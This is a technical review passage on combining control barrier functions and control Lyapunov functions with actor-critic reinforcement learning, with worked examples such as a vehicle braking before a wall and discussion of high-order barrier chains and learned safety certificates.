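# Control barrier and Lyapunov functions in actor-critic reinforcement learning

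## Barrier functions, Lyapunov functions and actor-critic learning

Control barrier functions and control Lyapunov functions are tools from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and other systems that change over time. Control barrier functions are used to test whether an action keeps a system inside a set of safe states, and control Lyapunov functions to test whether it brings the system closer to a goal state. Engineers first used both with controllers designed by hand. Researchers have since added them to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a controller by trial and error from a numerical reward. Much of that work uses actor-critic methods, in which one neural network chooses actions and another estimates the reward those actions will bring. In *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) describe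 methods that combine the two functions as the most active part of the area since 2022.

Training a walking robot shows why one might combine actor-critic learning with barrier or Lyapunov functions. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou et al., 2018) describes training Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, to walk on flat ground in about two hours, or 160,000 time steps. An untrained controller can make the robot lose its balance, and enough falls damage it. The researchers therefore penalized steep pitch angles and stretching the front legs under the body, the failures that most often required a manual reset. Such a penalty discourages falls but does not rule them out, and the algorithm learns about the penalty only by incurring it.

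### System, policy and reward

The state x is the list of numbers that describes a system at one moment, such as positions, speeds and joint angles. The action u is whatever the controller sets, such as a motor force. The dynamics are the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state or, in continuous time, into the state's rate of change, dx/dt.

Many methods assume control-affine dynamics:

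dx/dt = f(x) + g(x) u

Here f(x) is what the system does when the action is zero, and g(x) sets how strongly the action pushes on each part of the state. Both may depend on the state in complicated ways, but the action is only ever multiplied by g(x). A cart balancing a pole has this form, with the horizontal force on the cart as the action. Engineers rarely know f and g exactly. Zhao, Gatsis and Papachristodoulou (2023), in *Stable and Safe Reinforcement Learning via a Barrier-Lyapunov Actor-Critic Approach*, write the next state as f(x) + g(x)u + d(x). The first two terms are the nominal model, the approximate equations of motion known before learning starts, and d is an unknown remainder that the program estimates from data.

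A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. In most of the methods here, it gives a probability distribution over actions for each state, and the learner samples an action from it. After each action the system returns a reward r. The learner tries to maximise the expected discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is just below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts 0.37 times as much as an immediate one. The value function V(x) is the expected discounted sum from state x onwards under π, and Q(x, u) is the same sum when the first action is u.

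### One soft actor-critic update

Actor-critic methods descend from policy iteration, which alternates between computing the value function of the current policy and using that function to pick a better policy. With large neural networks, completing either step takes too much computation, so actor-critic methods alternate between small updates to the value function and the policy. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced the variant that Zhao and colleagues build on. This variant adds a bonus for randomness in the actor's choices, weighted by a temperature α, so that the actor keeps exploring.

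In each round the actor draws an action u in state x, the system moves to x′ and returns r, and the program stores (x, u, r, x′) in a replay buffer, a memory of past transitions. It then takes a random batch from the buffer and computes a target for the critic:

y = r + γ [ Q̄(x′, u′) − α log π(u′ | x′) ]

The action u′ is a fresh draw from the current actor, which is why transitions collected under an old actor stay useful. Q̄ is a slowly moving copy of the critic that steadies the target. The program changes the critic's weights to reduce ½(Q(x, u) − y)². It then changes the actor's weights to reduce

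α log π(u | x) − Q(x, u)

with u again a fresh draw, and this shifts probability towards actions that the critic rates highly. Finally it adjusts α to hold the average randomness near a chosen level and moves Q̄ a little towards Q. In practice Haarnoja and colleagues train two critics and use the lower of their estimates, because a single critic tends to overrate actions.

As an example of the critic's step, suppose r = −1.4, γ = 0.99, α = 0.2, Q̄(x′, u′) = −19 and log π(u′ | x′) = −0.5. The target is −1.4 + 0.99 × (−19 + 0.1) ≈ −20.11. If the critic's estimate is −20, it is 0.11 too high, and the update lowers it slightly.

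Haarnoja and colleagues proved that the exact procedure converges to the best policy in the class under consideration when the set of actions is finite and each half is run to completion. The neural network version approximates this procedure, and the proof does not cover it. Neither version limits the states the system may visit while learning.

### The barrier condition

Let h be a function of the state that is non-negative on the safe states and negative on all others. The safe set is forward invariant if a system that starts in it never leaves it. In continuous time, the barrier condition that secures this is

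dh/dt ≥ −c h(x), with c > 0

Far inside the set, h is large and the condition allows it to fall quickly. The permitted rate of fall shrinks near the boundary and reaches zero on the boundary itself, where h = 0. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) states the general form, in which any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero can replace c h. The function h is a control barrier function if, in every state of the region under study, some available action satisfies the condition.

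Their main theorem assumes that the gradient of h does not vanish on the boundary and that the controller is Lipschitz continuous, so a small change of state cannot produce an abrupt change of action. Any such controller that meets the condition everywhere keeps the safe set forward invariant. It also draws the state back towards the set if noise or a modelling error has pushed it out, provided the condition still holds outside the set.

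Learning programs work in discrete steps, and there the condition becomes

h(next state) ≥ (1 − η) h(state), with 0 < η ≤ 1

Write hₖ for the value of h after k steps. The guarantee then takes two lines:

h₁ ≥ (1 − η) h₀, and if hₖ ≥ (1 − η)ᵏ h₀, then

hₖ₊₁ ≥ (1 − η) hₖ ≥ (1 − η)ᵏ⁺¹ h₀.

So a system that starts with h₀ ≥ 0 and meets the condition at every step always has h ≥ 0. The 2026 paper *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* still uses this definition and guarantee. A small η lets h fall only slowly and keeps the system well away from the boundary, while η = 1 requires only that the next state be safe.

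The meaning of η depends on the step length. For example, η = 0.1 corresponds to c ≈ 1.05 per second with 0.1 s steps, but to c ≈ 10.5 per second, a much looser limit, with 0.01 s steps. Kushwaha and Biron use the opposite sign convention, defining the safe set by h ≤ 0, which only reverses the inequalities.

All of this requires every safe state to have an available action that meets the condition. This is the hard part of the definition to satisfy, and it can fail because of actuator limits or because the action affects h only after a delay (a relative degree above one).

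### The decrease condition

A control Lyapunov function L is zero at the goal, positive elsewhere, and such that some available action always makes it fall. A ball rolling on a flat surface with friction gives the intuition: its kinetic energy only ever drains away, so it must come to rest, though one may not know where. The decrease condition is

dL/dt ≤ −c L(x) in continuous time, or L(next state) ≤ (1 − β) L(state) in discrete time, with 0 < β ≤ 1.

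The argument used for h, with the inequalities reversed, gives L ≤ (1 − β)ᵏ times its starting value after k steps.

The bound on L is useful only if a small L means a small distance from the goal. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, therefore require L to lie between c₁ and c₂ times the squared distance, where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The distance at time t is then at most √(c₂/c₁) e^(−ct/2) times the initial distance. Under the weaker condition that L never rises, the system could stall before reaching the goal, so proving that it arrives takes a separate argument.

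### A vehicle and a wall

A vehicle is at p = 8 m on a straight track, with a wall at 10 m and a goal at 9.5 m. The controller sets the speed v directly and holds it for 0.1 s, so the next position is p + 0.1v.

Let h = 10 − p be the distance to the wall, and let η = 0.1. Currently h = 2, so h must be at least 1.8 after the step. The vehicle may therefore advance at most 0.2 m, which limits its speed to 2 m/s.

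With L = (9.5 − p)² and β = 0.1, L is now 2.25 and may be at most 2.025 after the step. The vehicle must therefore end the step within √2.025 ≈ 1.423 m of the goal, so it has to advance at least 0.077 m, which requires a speed of at least about 0.77 m/s. Every speed from that minimum up to 2 m/s passes both tests.

Neither condition is enough alone. A vehicle that never moves always satisfies the barrier condition, but it never reaches the goal. The decrease condition alone allows speeds up to 29 m/s, which would carry the vehicle through the wall to 10.9 m. It allows this because 10.9 m is nearer to the goal than 8 m is. The states with L ≤ 2.25 stretch from 8 m to 11 m, and the last metre of that range is behind the wall, so safety requires a separate function.

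If the vehicle always drove at the highest speed the barrier condition permits, its distance to the wall would be 2 × 0.9ᵏ m after k steps, which is 0.70 m after one second and 0.24 m after two, and would never reach zero. If it always drove at the lowest speed the decrease condition permits, it would be 0.89 m from the goal after one second and 0.11 m after five. For nearly the whole approach, the barrier condition sets the maximum speed and the decrease condition sets the minimum. In about the last 3 cm before the goal, the decrease condition also sets the maximum, because overshooting by too much would raise L.

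The choice of η and β matters a good deal. With η = 1, the vehicle could cover the whole 2 m in one step at 20 m/s and stop at the wall. With η = 0.03, the maximum allowed speed drops to 0.6 m/s, which is below the minimum, so no speed passes both tests. The example also simplifies the problem by letting the controller set the speed directly. A real vehicle sets a force and needs distance to brake, so h = 10 − p is no longer good enough.

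### Both tests in one program, without learning

For control-affine dynamics the rate of change of h is

dh/dt = ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x) u

where ∇h is the gradient of h. Once the state is known, this is linear in the action, and the same holds for L. Each test therefore divides the possible actions along a flat boundary, and choosing the cheapest action that passes is a quadratic program: a quadratic cost with linear constraints, which a computer solves quickly. In their 2019 overview Ames and colleagues give it in this form:

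minimise ½ uᵀHu + w δ²

subject to dL/dt ≤ −c_L L + δ and dh/dt ≥ −c_h h

H is a positive definite matrix that weights control effort, and c_L and c_h are the rates in the linear forms of the Lyapunov and barrier conditions. The slack variable δ makes progress a soft constraint by letting L fall more slowly than the Lyapunov condition requires, or even rise, with a penalty set by w. The barrier condition has no slack, so safety is a hard constraint.

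Ames and colleagues demonstrated the idea in 2016 on adaptive cruise control. They used L for the driver's chosen speed and the barrier function for the following distance. When the car ahead is slower than the chosen speed, the program cannot meet both requirements, so it relaxes the one on speed. They also gave sufficient conditions for the action to vary continuously, which the invariance theorem requires. Computation was already fast enough, since related programs with a Lyapunov function and force limits had run at 200 to 1,000 cycles per second on a human-sized walking robot and on scale-model cars.

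Some of this convenience is lost in discrete time, because the constraint now involves h at the next state, and a nonlinear h generally makes it nonlinear in the action. Zeng, Zhang and Sreenath (2020), in *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function*, note that such constraints are in general non-convex unless h is linear, so the problem may be nonlinear and harder to solve. They also object that a program that uses only the current state is greedy, in continuous time as well as discrete. On the track, with a large penalty on δ, it would pick a speed just under 0.77 m/s, which satisfies the constraint with the least effort, even if arriving sooner would be worth more. Their remedy is to plan several steps ahead with a model. Reinforcement learning offers another, since a value function already estimates future return.

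### Where the two functions came from

Lyapunov's original method dealt with differential equations that have no inputs. In 1983 Zvi Artstein proved that a smooth control Lyapunov function guarantees a stabilising feedback law, smooth everywhere except perhaps at the goal. His proof did not yield a usable formula. Sontag (1989), in *A 'universal' construction of Artstein's theorem on nonlinear stabilization*, supplied one. For a single input, write a = ∇L·f and b = ∇L·g. Then

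u = −(a + √(a² + b⁴)) / b

If a control Lyapunov function L changes at the rate a + bu under a scalar control u, Sontag's formula u = −(a + √(a² + b⁴))/b (with u = 0 where b = 0) makes L change at the rate −√(a² + b⁴), which is negative everywhere except at the goal.

On the track a = 0 and b = −3 at 8 m, so Sontag's formula gives 3 m/s. That speed fails the barrier condition with η = 0.1 but passes with η = 0.15. A vehicle that followed the formula at every step would stop at 9.5 m. A barrier condition with a fixed η can thus exclude behaviour that would never cause a collision, and how much it excludes depends on the designer's choice of η.

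Barrier functions have a longer and more complicated history, which Ames and colleagues trace in their 2019 overview. In the 1940s Nagumo showed that, for a smooth h with a non-zero gradient on the boundary, a set is invariant exactly when h does not decrease at the boundary. Others rediscovered the result several times. In the 2000s researchers verifying hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with sudden switches, introduced barrier certificates. An early version for systems with inputs required, in effect, that some action keep h from decreasing at every point in the set. On the track, this would forbid every move towards the wall, and therefore every move towards the goal. Ames and co-authors relaxed the requirement to the condition used today, which lets h decrease in the interior. For a closed and bounded set with a regular boundary, h satisfies this condition, and so is a control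 barrier function, whenever some controller can keep the set invariant.

Lyapunov functions were used in reinforcement learning well before barrier functions. Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, restricted the learner to actions that lower a Lyapunov function L. In their four test problems, the learner switched among a few base controllers, each designed with a Lyapunov function in mind. They first proved that if every permitted action either enters a target set or lowers L by at least a fixed amount Δ, the system enters the target set within L/Δ steps, rounded up, where L is taken at the starting state. A second theorem covers random systems. If L is bounded above and there is a fixed chance of descent at each step, the system reaches the target set with probability one, but the theorem gives no limit on the number of steps.

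The theorem with the deadline holds however the learner chooses its actions, even if it is exploring at random, half trained or badly trained. The theorem for random systems requires that, at every step outside the target set, the learner pick with at least some fixed probability an action that has a fixed chance of lowering L by Δ or entering the set. In simulation, the restricted learners also performed reasonably from the start and learned faster. Perkins and Barto acknowledged that someone has to find L first, which may be difficult, and that the restriction may exclude policies better than any it allows.

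### Limits at every step and limits on average

Most research on safe reinforcement learning took another road, the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard model of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. The constrained version adds a cost c for undesirable events and a limit d on the expected discounted total:

E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

This constraint still allows the vehicle to cross the wall. Let the cost be 1 for every step the vehicle spends behind the wall, with d = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. A policy satisfies the limit if the vehicle spends one step behind the wall in one run out of ten. It also satisfies the limit if this happens in every run, provided it happens at step 250 or later, because discounting has by then reduced the cost to about 0.08.

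A state-wise constraint must hold at every time step. Zhao and colleagues use the constraint h ≥ 0 because it is of this type, and when there are several limits, they require the state to stay in the intersection of all the safe sets. A chance constraint is weaker than a state-wise one, since it requires only that the whole trajectory stay safe with at least a stated probability.

Setting d = 0 closes the gap in theory, because if costs are never negative, an expected total of zero means that violations have probability zero. But a cost that appears only behind the wall provides no information at 8 m, so the learner must cross the wall to learn that crossing is bad. Zeng and colleagues describe the same weakness in planners that use plain distance limits, which do not affect the robot until an obstacle comes within reach of the planned steps. The barrier condition, by contrast, already restricts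 the speed 2 m from the wall. However, it requires predicting the next state before acting, and therefore a model of some quality, whereas an expected-cost method can work from recorded costs alone.

The word "Lyapunov" has different meanings in the two literatures. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses Lyapunov functions to enforce limits on expected total cost and does not address convergence to a goal state.

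### Four places for a certificate

A certificate is a barrier or Lyapunov function used to prove a property of the controlled system. It can be used at four places in the actor-critic loop. The last column of the table gives an example in which the actor proposes 3 m/s at 8 m, where the barrier condition with η = 0.1 allows at most 2 m/s.

| Place | What the designer adds | What happens to the 3 m/s |
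|---|---|---|
| Reward | A bonus when L falls, or a penalty when h falls too fast | The vehicle drives at 3 m/s and receives an altered reward |
| Action filter | A step that replaces an unsafe action by the nearest one that meets the barrier condition | The vehicle drives at 2 m/s |
| Actor's loss | A penalty for each condition that the actor's action fails | The vehicle drives at 3 m/s, and training pushes later proposals down |
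| Critic | A network that estimates the future discounted distance from the goal and serves as L | Nothing directly; the network supplies the L for the decrease condition |

Only the filter acts before the action reaches the system, so the two-line proof applies to the vehicle's actual behavior only when a filter is used and the predicted next state is right. A term in the actor's loss is averaged over the states in a batch. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the shortfall at 3 m/s is 1.8 − 1.7 = 0.1, and training pushes such shortfalls toward zero. Even if the average shortfall is small, the shortfall can be large in a state that was not in the batch. A reward term is weaker still, because the learner can trade it off against other rewards. Designers can also combine these placements, for instance by using a Lyapunov critic to supply the decrease condition in the actor's loss.

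## Constructing a barrier function that the system can obey

To use the barrier condition, someone must first supply a function h. A designer usually knows which states count as failures, such as a vehicle touching a wall. Constructing a valid h takes more work because it must also account for the limits of the system's motors and brakes.

### Distance is not enough

In the track example, the controller now sets the vehicle's acceleration a, and the brakes deliver at most 3 m/s². The distance to the wall is z, and the speed towards it is v. At z = 2 m and v = 4 m/s, the function h = z is positive, so the state counts as safe. But stopping from 4 m/s takes at least 4²/(2 × 3) ≈ 2.67 m, so even under full braking the vehicle reaches the wall after 0.67 s, still moving at 2 m/s.

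Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *NLBAC*, the successor to the barrier-Lyapunov actor-critic of 2023, separate states that already violate a limit from irrecoverable states, where no violation has happened yet but no controller can rule one out. A valid h has to be negative on both. For the vehicle, the repair is to subtract the stopping distance:

h = z − v²/(2 × 3) when v ≥ 0, and h = z when the vehicle is moving away from the wall.

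In the state above, h = 2 − 2.67 = −0.67, which correctly marks the crash as unavoidable. To check that h is valid, differentiate it. Since dz/dt = −v and dv/dt = a,

dh/dt = −v − (v/3) a = −v (1 + a/3)

Full braking (a = −3) makes dh/dt zero, so in any state with h ≥ 0 it satisfies dh/dt ≥ −c h for every positive c. In discrete time, full braking leaves h unchanged from one step to the next, so it satisfies the discrete-time condition for every η. The set of states with h ≥ 0 is also as large as possible, because the vehicle hits the wall from any state outside it.

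The guarantee depends on the brakes delivering the 3 m/s² assumed in the formula. If the track is wet and they deliver only 2 m/s², a vehicle that starts on the boundary at 4 m/s hits the wall at 2.3 m/s. An h is therefore valid only for a particular system and its action limits. *Learning-based Parameterized Barrier Function for Safety-Critical Control of Unknown Systems* (2024) makes this explicit by requiring that the best admissible action satisfy the condition.

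Stopping distance has a simple formula here because the vehicle moves along one line and brakes at a constant rate. In *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, Xiao and Belta (2019) point out that earlier work on cruise control also used the minimum braking distance, but that this distance may need to be approximated when the dynamics are nonlinear. They say the conflict between barrier conditions and action limits is hard to resolve in high-dimensional systems.

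### Relative degree and the high-order chain

The first derivative of h = z is −v, which does not contain the action, and the second is −a, which does. The relative degree, the number of derivatives needed before the action appears, is therefore two. The ordinary barrier condition becomes −v ≥ −c z, and the action cannot change whether that holds at the present instant.

The tasks in the 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues have relative degrees from one to three. In car following, the relative degree is two because the controller sets acceleration and the constraint is on the gap between cars. In a planar quadcopter task, it is three because the actions are the turning rate and the rate of change of thrust. For a wheeled robot, the researchers measured the distance to obstacles from a point slightly ahead of the robot. Both turning and driving move that point, so both actions directly affect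 the rate of change of h, and the relative degree is one.

Xiao and Belta handle higher relative degrees with a chain of functions. For relative degree two it is

ψ₀ = h

ψ₁ = dψ₀/dt + α₁(ψ₀)

ψ₂ = dψ₁/dt + α₂(ψ₁)

where α₁ and α₂ are strictly increasing functions that are zero at zero. The action first appears in ψ₂, and the controller must keep ψ₂ ≥ 0. The proof runs backwards along the chain. If ψ₂ is never negative, then dψ₁/dt ≥ −α₂(ψ₁), which is an ordinary barrier condition on ψ₁. So if ψ₁ starts non-negative, it stays non-negative. That in turn is a barrier condition on ψ₀, so h stays non-negative too, provided it started that way. A system of relative degree five needs five such links.

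With linear functions α₁(s) = k₁s and α₂(s) = k₂s, the condition for the vehicle is

a ≤ k₁k₂ z − (k₁ + k₂) v

In discrete time, differences replace derivatives. With rates η₁ and η₂ the two-link chain becomes

h₂ ≥ (2 − η₁ − η₂) h₁ − (1 − η₁)(1 − η₂) h₀

where h₁ and h₂ are the values one and two steps ahead. Checking it therefore requires predicting two steps, and a relative degree of three requires three.

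The proof needs both h and ψ₁ to be non-negative at the start. *High-Order Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes that the method secures only the intersection of the sets in the chain. In *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control*, Moon, Orosz and Fathy (2026) give the example of an object that must stay at least 3 m from an origin, with a wall 1 m from the origin. When the controller set the velocity directly, the barrier condition kept the object safe from every safe starting point. When the controller set the acceleration and the object started at 5 m, moving at 25 m/s towards the wall, it hit the wall, although h was positive at the start and the simulation put no limit on acceleration. With their k₁ of 4.5 per second, ψ₁ started at −25 + 4.5 × 2 = −16, so the theorem did not apply.

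Moon and colleagues fix this with a term that grows without bound as the object nears the wall, and they prove that the object never reaches the wall. The proof assumes unlimited acceleration. Stopping from 25 m/s in the 4 m before the wall requires a deceleration of at least 78 m/s², far more than a car can achieve.

Action limits can make the chain fail even when the initial state satisfies it. In the earlier example of the vehicle at 2 m and 4 m/s, setting k₁ = 3 and k₂ = 4.5 gives ψ₁ = −4 + 6 = 2. The condition is then a ≤ 27 − 30 = −3, which the brakes can just deliver. After 0.1 s of full braking, however, the condition requires a deceleration of nearly 6 m/s², which is beyond the brakes' limit. A state can therefore pass the test even though a crash is already unavoidable.

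A smaller k₁ avoids this. On the edge of the permitted set, where ψ₁ = 0, the condition requires braking at k₁v, and inside the set it requires no more than that. If the vehicle never exceeds 4 m/s, k₁ = 0.75 keeps the requirement within 3 m/s². The price is a larger distance: the vehicle must stay v/0.75 from the wall, which is 5.33 m at 4 m/s, twice the stopping distance. At 1 m/s it must stay 1.33 m away, eight times the stopping distance. Choosing α₁(z) = √(6z) instead removes the excess, since ψ₁ ≥ 0 then means v² ≤ 6z, exactly the set of the repaired h. (The square root has no derivative at zero, so Xiao and Belta's theorem does not cover it there.)

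For some systems no choice of α₁ and α₂ works. *A model-free approach to control barrier functions for higher-order systems* (2026) gives an example in which the action's effect on the second derivative is proportional to one of the state variables, so it vanishes when that variable is zero. Similarly, the action has no immediate effect on the vehicle's repaired h at a standstill, but this does no harm because dh/dt is zero there and the condition holds anyway.

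### How fast h may fall

Once h is valid, the designer still has to choose η, or c in continuous time. Suppose the vehicle approaches the wall at v = 4 m/s and brakes only as hard as the condition on the repaired h requires. It can coast while c h ≥ v, so it has to start braking at a distance of v²/6 + v/c from the wall.

| c (per second) | η for 0.1 s steps | Distance at which braking starts | Braking 0.1 s later |
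|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 6.67 m | 0.3 m/s² |
| 4 | 0.33 | 3.67 m | 1.0 m/s² |
| 20 | 0.86 | 2.87 m | 2.6 m/s² |

With a small c, the vehicle starts to slow down 4 m before it has to. With c = 20, it drives normally until 20 cm before the last possible braking point and then brakes almost fully. All three settings are safe if the model and the brakes are exactly as assumed, but c = 20 leaves little room for error.

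The shape of the functions in the chain also affects when the constraint intervenes and how hard the car must brake. Xiao and Belta simulated a car at 20 m/s, 100 m behind another at 13.89 m/s, with a minimum gap of 10 m. They compared a chain with a square root in its second link, an all-linear chain and an all-quadratic one. The square-root version restricted the car from the start, and in one setting the car never reached its desired speed. The quadratic version intervened last but tended to require harder braking. In a later comparison with adjusted weights, the gap after 20 s was within a millimetre of the minimum for the square-root and linear versions, but still 13 m above it for the quadratic version.

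To respect a braking limit of 0.4 times gravity, they multiplied α₁ and α₂ by a weight and lowered it until the simulated braking stayed within the limit. They left the limit out of the quadratic program, so they checked it only along the simulated trajectories, not at every state in the set. The weight cannot go to zero, because ψ₁ must be non-negative at the start. The car starts out closing at 6.11 m/s with 90 m to spare, so a linear α₁ needs a weight of at least 0.07 per second.

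The rate η can be learned instead of chosen by hand. In *Safe model-based Reinforcement Learning via Model Predictive Control and Control Barrier Functions*, Dzhumageldyev, Airaldi and Dabiri (2025) tried three versions of this inside a predictive controller, which plans several steps ahead with a model and applies the first action of the plan. In the first, the planner picks the rate for each step and obstacle, and learning adjusts a reference rate and the penalty for departing from it. In the second, a neural network computes the rate from the predicted state and the values of h. In the third, the network also has a memory of earlier steps.

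With one fixed obstacle, training cut the total cost of a run from 21,712 to 7,156 in the first version and from 21,892 to 6,627 in the second. The network's rate was low at the start, rose on open ground and fell again near the obstacle. However, training also adjusted the planner's terminal cost, which scores the end of each plan. In the first version the reference rate and its penalty hardly changed, so the terminal cost probably accounts for most of the improvement. An experiment with a fixed η and a learned terminal cost would have separated the two effects.

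In a harder task with two moving obstacles and one fixed one, the second version's controller collided before training but avoided the obstacles afterwards. The version with memory reached a lower cost, 14,026 against 15,194, and needed about 170 fewer episodes.

None of the three versions guarantees safety. The controller sets an acceleration of limited size, but h depends only on position, so, like the distance to the wall, it is positive in some irrecoverable states. Tuning η cannot fix this defect. Dzhumageldyev and colleagues acknowledge that limits on the action can make the barrier condition impossible to satisfy, so they let the planner violate it with a penalty.

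### Barriers fitted to labelled states

When nobody can write down h, a neural network can learn it from examples of safe and unsafe states. *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) uses a simulated 36-beam laser scanner to label the states. The training loss penalises the network when its output is not clearly positive on a safe state or not clearly negative on an unsafe one. It also penalises visited states and actions for which a learned model predicts that the barrier condition fails. Errors on unsafe states count double, and the output on those states must clear a wider margin, so the learned boundary tends to be cautious.

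What the network learns depends on how the labels define "safe". If the label records only whether the robot is touching an obstacle, the vehicle at 2 m and 4 m/s is labelled safe. This does little harm for robots whose velocity the controller sets directly. For a robot whose acceleration the controller sets, Kaypak and colleagues enlarge the collision outline in proportion to the square of the approach speed before labelling, which is another form of the stopping-distance repair. They describe the need for such elaborate labelling in high-order systems as a limitation of the method.

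The experiments covered three simulated robots on two tasks each, with five trained controllers per task and 200 episodes per controller, and found no violations. Early in training, the planner often found no action that satisfied the learned condition and fell back on a recovery mode, but this did not happen in the final evaluation. These results are good evidence for the states the robots visited. The paper's bounds on the probability of leaving the safe set also require the learned set to lie inside the true one, which the training loss encourages but does not ensure.

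### A value function as the barrier

A label describes a single state, whereas a value function summarizes everything that follows from it. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) uses this property to learn barrier functions by reinforcement learning, and recommends the approach especially when safety depends directly on sensor readings.

Zhao and colleagues train such a function alongside the actor. After every step the system returns a barrier signal b, which is 0 if the state violates no limit and −m if it does, where m is a positive constant. The certificate of a policy π is the expected discounted sum

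H(x) = E[b₀ + γb₁ + γ²b₂ + …]

starting from state x and following π. The program trains it like any other critic, with b in place of the reward.

Let S(π) be the set of states from which π causes a violation with probability zero. H is zero exactly on S(π). Inside S(π), every term of the sum is zero, so H = 0. From any other state, a violation has positive probability at some step n, so H is at most γⁿ E[bₙ], which is negative.

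A vehicle 2 m from a wall and approaching it at 4 m/s passes the wall at the seventh 0.1 s step, even under full braking. If the episode ends there, the certificate at the starting state is H = −0.99⁷ m ≈ −0.93 m. It is clearly negative well before the crash, and nobody had to label the state or derive a stopping distance.

### Why the safe set grows

To improve a policy πₙ, Zhao and colleagues choose πₙ₊₁ so that in every state x it solves

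maximise V(x′) subject to H(x′) ≥ (1 − η) H(x)

Here V and H are the value function and certificate of the old policy, and x′ is the next state under the new one. The theorem assumes η ≥ 1 and a first policy that keeps some states safe. Under these assumptions, S(πₙ) never shrinks and converges to the set of states that some policy could keep safe.

If x is in S(πₙ), then H(x) = 0, so the constraint requires H(x′) ≥ 0. Since H is never positive, H(x′) = 0, and x′ is also in S(πₙ). The same argument applies at x′ and at every later step, so the new policy, starting from x, never leaves S(πₙ) and never causes a violation. An action that satisfies the constraint always exists, because the old policy's action does.

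If a state outside S(πₙ) is not itself a violation and some action leads from it into S(πₙ), the new policy picks such an action. The first argument applies from then on, so the state belongs to S(πₙ₊₁).

For example, suppose the first policy always brakes at 1 m/s². At 4 m/s it needs 8 m to stop, so the edge of its safe set at that speed is at 8 m. One 0.1 s step of full braking takes the vehicle from 7.23 m into that set, so after one update the edge at 4 m/s is at 7.23 m or closer. It can never be closer than 2.67 m, the distance the vehicle needs to stop under full braking.

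The reward part of the theorem follows similarly. On S(πₙ) the old policy's action is always available, so the new policy's action leads to a next state at least as valuable. Repeating this comparison at each step shows that the new policy's value is at least as high. This argument assumes the reward depends only on the state.

The condition η ≥ 1 seems at odds with a barrier condition in which η is at most 1. In an unsafe state, the constraint with η = 1 requires a return to S(πₙ) in a single step, and with η > 1 its right-hand side is positive, so no action can satisfy it. Zhao and colleagues assume that where no action satisfies the constraint, the new policy takes the action with the highest H(x′). Either way, the new policy picks an action with the highest H(x′) in every state, and the reward only breaks ties. The procedure is therefore ordinary policy iteration on the barrier signal,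 which is why it can find every state that some policy could keep safe. With finitely many states and actions, policy iteration is known to reach the optimum. For continuous states, Zhao and colleagues also require every update that finds new safe states to add a region of non-zero size.

### What the theorem assumes

The central assumption is that the optimiser solves the constrained problem exactly in every state. In practice, gradient steps on a batch of states find a policy close to the previous one. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the result is usually only a local optimum, with a safe set smaller than the largest possible. If the new policy breaks the constraint in even one state of S(πₙ), the first step of the proof fails for every trajectory that passes through that state, and S(πₙ₊₁) may be smaller than S(πₙ).

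Exploration causes another problem, because the actor in soft actor-critic gives some probability to every range of permitted actions. A vehicle driven this way will eventually accelerate for long enough to hit the wall, wherever it starts. Strictly speaking, S(π) is then empty, and the theorem has no policy to start from. The argument can apply to a policy that always takes the actor's average action, but then H has to be the certificate of that policy and not of the one that explores.

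Zhao and colleagues also assume that a violation follows any irrecoverable state within some fixed number of steps N. If the system and policy are deterministic, this ensures that H is at most −mγᴺ in every unsafe state. With γ = 0.99, this bound is −0.37 m for N = 100, but only −0.007 m for N = 500. H would be negative in these states even without the assumption, because one possible violation at any later time is enough to make it negative.

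### When zero is only approximately zero

H is zero throughout the safe set and negative elsewhere, but a trained network never outputs exactly zero throughout a region. Subtracting any margin from H to allow for this error makes it negative in every state, so no safe states remain. Adding a margin classifies as safe some states from which the policy will crash. Errors matter less for a hand-made h. If z − v²/6 is wrong by up to 5 cm, the designer can subtract 5 cm and lose only a thin strip of the safe set.

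Suppose m = 1, γ = 0.99 and the network's error is up to 0.05. A state from which the policy crashes 300 steps later has H ≈ −0.049, which differs from zero by less than the error. Several of Zhao and colleagues' tasks use a 0.02 s step, so the crash would be 6 s away. This is tolerable for a car, because H falls towards −1 as the car nears the wall and there is still time to brake. A heavy ship needs minutes to turn, so its last chance to avoid a collision may pass while H is still within the error.

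The certificate also jumps at the edge of the safe set. Just outside the braking curve at 4 m/s, a fully braking vehicle crashes after about 14 steps, so H goes from 0 to about −0.87 m with no values in between. A continuous network has to replace the jump with a slope, so it will classify some safe states as unsafe or give some states where a crash is unavoidable a value close to zero. Inside the set, H is flat, so its value doesn't depend on how far away the edge is. The constraint there compares two small errors, and η no longer controls how early the system slows down.

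In the two tasks where Zhao and colleagues tried both kinds of barrier, the learned certificate was not clearly worse than the hand-made barrier. Over the last 50 episodes, the average safety cost for the wheeled robot was 0.51 with the learned certificate and 0.00 with the hand-made barrier. For the planar quadcopter, it was 0.28 with the learned certificate and 0.66 with the hand-made barrier. However, they warn of more violations early in training, when the network has learned little.

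Such totals measure the policy and its certificate together. A policy can finish every episode without a violation even if H is badly wrong in states the policy no longer visits, and those errors would affect another controller that relied on the same H. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* reports that standard reinforcement learning metrics do not show whether a learned barrier can serve as a safety constraint, and proposes separate metrics for the barrier. Kushwaha and Biron list the validity of certificates under function approximation as an open problem for Lyapunov methods, where a network must also satisfy an inequality in every state, not just on average.

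## Obtaining a Lyapunov function, by design or by learning

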